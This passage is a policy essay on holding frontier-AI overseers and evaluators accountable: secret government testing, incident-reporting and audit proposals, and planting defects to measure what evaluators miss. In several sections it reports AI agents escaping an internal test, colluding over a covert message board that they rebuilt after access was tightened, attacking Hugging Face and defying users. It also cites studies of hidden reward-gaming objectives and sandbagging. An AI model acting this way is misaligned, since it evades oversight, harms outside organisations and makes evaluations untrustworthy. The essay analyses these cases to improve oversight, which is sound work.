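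King himself wants Congress to close two loopholes. A company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a company that spent far more than $10 billion on research could avoid the IVO if its revenue was low. The bill also defines a frontier model by a minimum amount of computing power used to train it, which the Under Secretary may raise but not lower. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than that minimum, the rules would not cover those models and the incident totals would not include them.

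In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor.

### The government's own testing

Federal officials already review frontier models before release without the FRONTIER Act, mostly out of public view. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test new models before deploying them. Within a week it had removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the testing and had published reports on some of its reviews. Administration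 officials later told the center to pause those reports while agencies carried out the president's latest AI order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited by Gizmodo.

That order, signed by Trump on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In August the White House showed the framework to a group of companies but decided not to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Company representatives could not scan or photograph the document, so they were relying largely on memory, Axios found.

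Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. One person involved summed up the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". With a definition that loose, the government could decide after an accident that the model had never been its responsibility.

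The White House has not publicly explained the secrecy. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and an official later said only that it was still working with industry on putting the framework into practice. Forlini suggested national security and a wish to avoid input from outside experts as possible reasons. Security could justify hiding the tests, since a published list of dangerous cyber skills might help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is a much weaker reason for hiding who reviews a model, which models qualify and what legal authority the reviewers have. The developers, who would gain the most from gaming the tests, have already seen the document.

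Critics of different political outlooks have objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours small government, argued that the approach violates the rule of law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor also found companies worried that firms the White House had not briefed would know too little about the reviews to take part.

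On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework, its participants and its legal basis, and then sued them. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records will lose their value within weeks, because new models are already going through the secret reviews. As of 1 September, according to a sworn declaration from Protect Democracy (2026), the Treasury and a Commerce Department bureau had not acknowledged the requests. The White House science office had replied that it could not accept a request as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email. By then, agencies had missed the ten-day deadline to decide on an urgent request, but the normal deadline of 20 working days had not quite passed. The government was still withholding the details in November, according to The Information's *Trump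 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The reviewers may already have missed a risk. Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and a version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack on Hugging Face the same month. The reviewers may have been checking for something else, such as whether customers could misuse the model, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test that the government may never have seen. But without seeing the framework or the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers overlooked a warning sign or were never asked to look for one.

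## Designs that could keep AI overseers candid

No American law requires anyone to find out whether the government's reviewers missed a warning about GPT-5.6. Most proposals for better AI oversight would not change that, because they focus on what developers might hide. Three of the most detailed proposals date from 2026.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief by Zaheed Kara for the nonprofit research group GovAI, notes that the public learned of the year's worst incidents from researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and AI firms, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Kara wants developers to report near misses, including those during training,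 testing and internal use, and to preserve the data an investigator would need. He also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, and a trial of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would have to check that they made them. None of the seven recommendations covers what officials did with an earlier warning.

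METR published its own proposal on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible for the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outside researchers lead, or at least review in depth, inquiries into the worst ones. Investigators would establish which safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they might have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months,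 but it got six days for its own inquiry in August.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask more of the overseers themselves. Some of the paper's 48 authors come from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI. The paper grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more access to secret information and an assessment of the whole company. A level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

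A level printed on the front of a report would make it harder for an evaluator to exaggerate how much it had checked. METR volunteered that its October review of Anthropic relied on a single internal document, and a standard label would oblige less forthcoming evaluators to disclose such limits. But the levels mainly measure how much an audit relies on the company's word, and a careless auditor can miss things at any level. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't choose a lenient one, and wait before moving between industry and auditing. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", similar to the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That body would need an overseer too, and if it copied the PCAOB's confidential rounds of objections, outsiders would again struggle to tell whether it had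 become too lenient.

### An inquiry that starts by itself

An AI version of the material loss review, which follows a costly American bank failure, would need a trigger other than an insurance loss. The trigger should be an event that outsiders can see and the overseer can't reclassify, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, a person dying, or an evaluator withdrawing an approval. The body that writes the post-mortem should also decide whether the trigger has been met, since the overseer would have a strong reason to argue that an event didn't quite meet it.

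The report would have to cover which warnings officials received, who read them and why they did or didn't act. That depends on notes made at the time. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, describes how OpenAI's security staff noticed, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The staff who led a later security response didn't know about the message board. After they tightened access and the evaluation resumed, the agents set one up again. Singh wants the company to record its evidence and reasons whenever it restarts work after a failure. An overseer could do the same whenever it closes a warning. The notes would also protect staff who made a sensible decision that turned out badly.

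Near misses are harder to investigate fully because there are so many. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, counts them as incidents even when nobody is harmed. But The Decoder mentions that METR documented 44 cases of agents defying their users in a single report on four companies. If a full inquiry occupied three people for two months, 44 inquiries would take 22 person-years. A more practical rule would require a full post-mortem for every serious event and for a random sample of the rest. Because the sample would be random, overseers couldn't predict which of their less prominent decisions someone would reopen.

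The best argument against a long inquiry is that new models come out quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a six-month post-mortem could appear one or two models too late. Publishing an early statement of basic facts, which METR also suggests, would help. Delay also matters less for the findings about the overseer, because an agency's habits usually outlast the model that exposed them.

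### A permanent accident investigator

An automatic inquiry is of little use if investigators have to ask the developer for access. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, complained that as far as they knew, the only people to examine the Hugging Face attack "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body, modeled on the NTSB, that can compel documents and testimony, has the staff to examine the systems involved, and can work with outside experts such as METR.

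The power to compel evidence matters more in AI than the comparison with aircraft might suggest, because much of the evidence never becomes public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that existing reporting processes rely largely on public data, which leaves out the agent's written reasoning and browser history. A subpoena for documents wouldn't be enough, because investigators have to run a model to test why it misbehaved. The law would need to require the developer to keep the model in working order, much as airlines must preserve wreckage.

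The investigator would have to be outside the Commerce Department, because it would examine the Under Secretary's conduct, among other things. It would also need its own statute, to avoid being disbanded like the Cyber Safety Review Board.

The investigator would need a permanent staff of expensive specialists, some of whom would otherwise be testing models before anything went wrong. More seriously, researchers have no settled way to establish why a model broke its rules, so an official finding of "probable cause" might overstate what is known. That is a good reason to let the investigator publish several explanations with rough odds, but the evidence is still worth collecting. The problem hardly affects findings about the overseer, such as whether an official read a warning in March, because these are ordinary questions of fact.

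### An inspector general with a duty to look

If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department's inspector general could already investigate the new Under Secretary, so Congress wouldn't have to create another office. Congress could require the inspector general to review the Under Secretary's part in every serious incident and to reopen a random sample of closed warnings each year. Reopening closed warnings would address those that officials dismiss and nobody hears of again.

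The office would need a few people who understand frontier models and have clearance to read about them, and AI companies might pay these people far more. A bigger problem is that the president could dismiss this inspector general as abruptly as those removed in January 2025. Giving the GAO a parallel duty would partly guard against this, since the president can't dismiss its head.

Neither office would normally have authority over a private evaluator such as METR. An internal auditor who reports to the evaluator's board, not to its managers, would be a cheaper substitute. Gomez and colleagues recommend that arrangement for developers, but an organisation need not be a large company to adopt it. The auditor would still work for the organisation being audited, so the board would have to publish at least the number of errors found.

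### Assigned evaluators and a common pool

A developer that chooses its evaluator can replace one that embarrasses it. A common pool would remove that choice. Every frontier developer would pay a levy, and a separate body would assign the evaluators and pay them a flat fee regardless of their findings. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues reviewed nine auditing regimes in other industries. They say publicly appointed auditors also want to be chosen again, but compete on quality instead of leniency. The Gujarat trial supports a pool, though it tested random assignment and central payment only in combination with back-checks.

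METR needs the companies' permission more than it needs money. It takes no fees from them and reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A pool would help such an evaluator only if companies had to admit the evaluator assigned to them. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but a pledge to find a partner is much weaker than a duty to admit whichever evaluator is assigned from the pool.

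The shortage of experts makes random assignment difficult. Suppose three evaluators are competent to examine five developers, and each has a disqualifying tie to two of them. Developers would have fewer than two eligible evaluators on average, so the assignment would hardly be random. Governments could train more people, but Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They propose keeping the most safety-critical model tests in public hands and leaving much of the other work, such as checks on company governance, to private firms under public supervision.

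Whoever ran the pool would also have considerable power. A government that disliked bad news could assign a timid evaluator or let the fund run out of money. Drawing evaluators' names in public from a published list would make it harder to pick a timid one, and a levy fixed in law would help protect the fund.

### Who decides what readers may see

An evaluator with a right to publish still has to protect real secrets. METR puts a developer's internal incidents in its most sensitive category of information, alongside model architectures, training methods and release dates. This makes sense for security, because an account of an incident can reveal how to repeat it, but it also gives evidence of a failure the same protection as a trade secret.

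A fairer arrangement would let the developer propose redactions and require an outside reviewer to accept or reject each one within a few weeks, on grounds set out in law. The evaluator could always tell readers which conclusions depended on missing material, as METR could in November. The reviewer should not be the regulator, which may have its own reasons to keep a passage hidden. The FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this role. A small panel of judges or a security-cleared team at the GAO would have less reason to hide a passage.

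Researchers disagree about how much of an evaluation should be made public. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If readers see only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice. Cotra also expects competitors to learn safety methods from one another's published reports. Brundage and colleagues think many details should stay confidential and need experts to interpret them, so they would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give outsiders a summary or a redacted version.

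The cautious view is right for a description of how to break out of a test environment, but it is weaker as a check on overseers because it limits the full text to the people most likely to be satisfied with a flattering report. Full openness is hard even for those who favour it. Cotra says METR's Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but not the team's prompts or code, so nobody outside could repeat the analysis exactly.

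A second evaluator could privately repeat the first team's evaluation. Gomez and colleagues discuss giving auditors different levels of access, or "clean rooms" where they can work with sensitive material in a controlled setting. Someone from a rival evaluator could spend a week in one and then publish a single sentence on whether the evidence supported the first team's conclusion. The developer would have to trust another outsider, but readers would no longer have to rely on only one team's account.

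### Protection for the evaluators' own staff

Someone who helped write a report is usually the first to know that it understates problems. David Graham could take his complaint about the FDA to the Senate, but a junior researcher at an AI evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the evidence belongs to a developer that might sue. California's SB 53 includes special protections for whistleblowers, but they are meant for developers' employees rather than evaluators'.

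A law could let evaluators' staff take such a concern, with the documents, to an inspector general or the accident investigator, and bar both the evaluator and the developer from punishing them. Developers would object that every extra channel increases the risk of a leak, and some might respond by showing evaluators less. Protecting only reports made to cleared recipients would address much of this objection. American aviation has had a confidential channel separate from its regulator since 1976. NASA, which cannot punish pilots or air traffic controllers, collects their safety reports and removes the names before sharing them.

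Anonymity may be impossible in a very small team. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, so a complaint from inside the team would have had to come from one of them. Routinely publishing disagreements may work better, as the FDA must do when it approves a new kind of drug. Brinsa reports that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment shared its main conclusion, which implies that some did not. A paragraph from the dissenters would take little effort to write and would show readers where the judgement was closest.

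### A public record of judgements

Overseers could also publish a running list of their own conclusions, with the date of each, how confident they were at the time and what happened later. Without one, outsiders have to reconstruct the record from scattered reports, and they remember disasters better than quiet successes.

Brundage and colleagues would require every audit finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically if one of them failed. This could make revision feel routine, and so make it easier to admit that a finding no longer holds. But an evaluator that had misread its data might use the rule to hide the mistake, by letting the finding expire after the next model update. The record of expired findings should therefore separate those that went out of date from those that were wrong when issued.

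Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) shows why such a list would be useful. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wrote that checking only the final version before release could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only that version. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so the argument served its interests, but it was still a candid statement about a common method. A public list would let readers see which earlier reassurances had depended on that method.

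Catastrophes are rare, so an evaluator that always wrote "the risk is low" could have an excellent track record for years. More frequent predictions, such as whether a developer will fix a named flaw by June, would better test its judgement.

### Planting defects to measure misses

Nobody knows how many real defects a model has, so nobody can say what share an evaluator missed. A testing body can get round this by hiding defects of its own and counting how many the evaluator finds. If an evaluator overlooks a share m of them, and its chances on each are independent, it will find all n with probability

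(1 − m)ⁿ

An evaluator that misses 20% of defects has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of finding every planted defect if there are five, and about a 1% chance if there are twenty.

| Defects planted | Chance of a perfect score if it overlooks 20% | Share it could overlook and still score perfectly one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 14% |
| 60 | almost nil | 5% |

A perfect score on a short test is therefore weak evidence. A long test is also less informative if the defects resemble one another. Suppose twenty defects come in four kinds, and the evaluator finds either all five of a kind or none of them. If it has a 20% chance of missing each kind, its chance of a perfect score is 0.8⁴, or 41%, compared with about 1% if it could miss each defect independently. The testers should also include models without defects, because an evaluator that flagged every model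 would otherwise get a perfect score.

The share of planted defects an evaluator finds can then be used to correct its count of real ones. If the evaluator finds 16 of 20 planted defects and eight real ones, the best guess is that there are ten real defects and it missed two. This works only if real defects are as easy to find as planted ones.

In a blind exercise described in the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed would score well with the programs that grade answers during training. Four teams then examined the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. The fourth team had only a customer's access and failed. This supports the demand for deeper access, although four teams are far too few to estimate how often such audits miss a hidden aim.

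In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a group led by the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Black and colleagues) had one team train some models to underperform on purpose. A second team could not reliably tell them from honest models. Further training on the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which risked false alarms. Both exercises tested research methods, whereas a regular programme would test working evaluators and publish their scores.

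Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. Someone has to think of a defect before planting it, and the brief extra training used to plant it can leave traces that a flaw from ordinary training would not. The searchers also know that there is probably something to find, whereas an evaluator with a deadline may half expect to find nothing. Some failures are very hard to plant. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed discoveries to one another over weeks, and searching for a flaw hidden in a single model would have been poor practice for spotting that.

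Attacks on a live system come closer. METR sent a staff member to spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. They tested the developers' defences, but another organisation could test METR's evaluations in the same way. It would have to keep inventing defects, because evaluators would soon learn the old ones.

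### Penalties that discourage looking

In 2015, undercover testers from the Homeland Security inspector general's office got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials who spoke to ABC News. The department promptly reassigned the acting head of the screening agency. The reassignment may have been deserved, but it gave other agency heads little reason to order a similar test.

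The inequality in the first section applies to an overseer that has already found its miss, but an overseer can also choose not to look. Suppose there is a 30% chance that its files contain a miss, and that it loses 10 units if it admits the miss or outsiders discover it. If it looks and has to disclose what it finds, it expects to lose 3. If it doesn't look, and outsiders would discover a miss 40% of the time, it expects to lose only 1.2, and it can honestly say it didn't know. A duty to disclose would therefore make not looking more attractive. To reverse this, the overseer would have to face an extra penalty of more than 15 whenever outsiders found a miss it hadn't looked for. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the overseer's wish to prevent harm, which for many staff would be reason enough to look.

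Legal protection for honest mistakes would make it less risky for overseers to look for their own errors. Kara proposes testing this protection with developers, and Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who follow established good practice, provided that victims could still recover their losses. An overseer's protection could depend on reporting its own error within a fixed time, before anyone else found it. A fair objection is that a negligent evaluator could escape liability by confessing quickly. Limiting protection for repeated errors of the same kind would deal with the worst cases, and nobody should get protection for an error they had concealed.

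Protected overseers can still decide not to look for their own failures. Random back-checks by someone else remove that choice. If the checks happen every few months, one bad score is only part of a series and is less likely to end a career.
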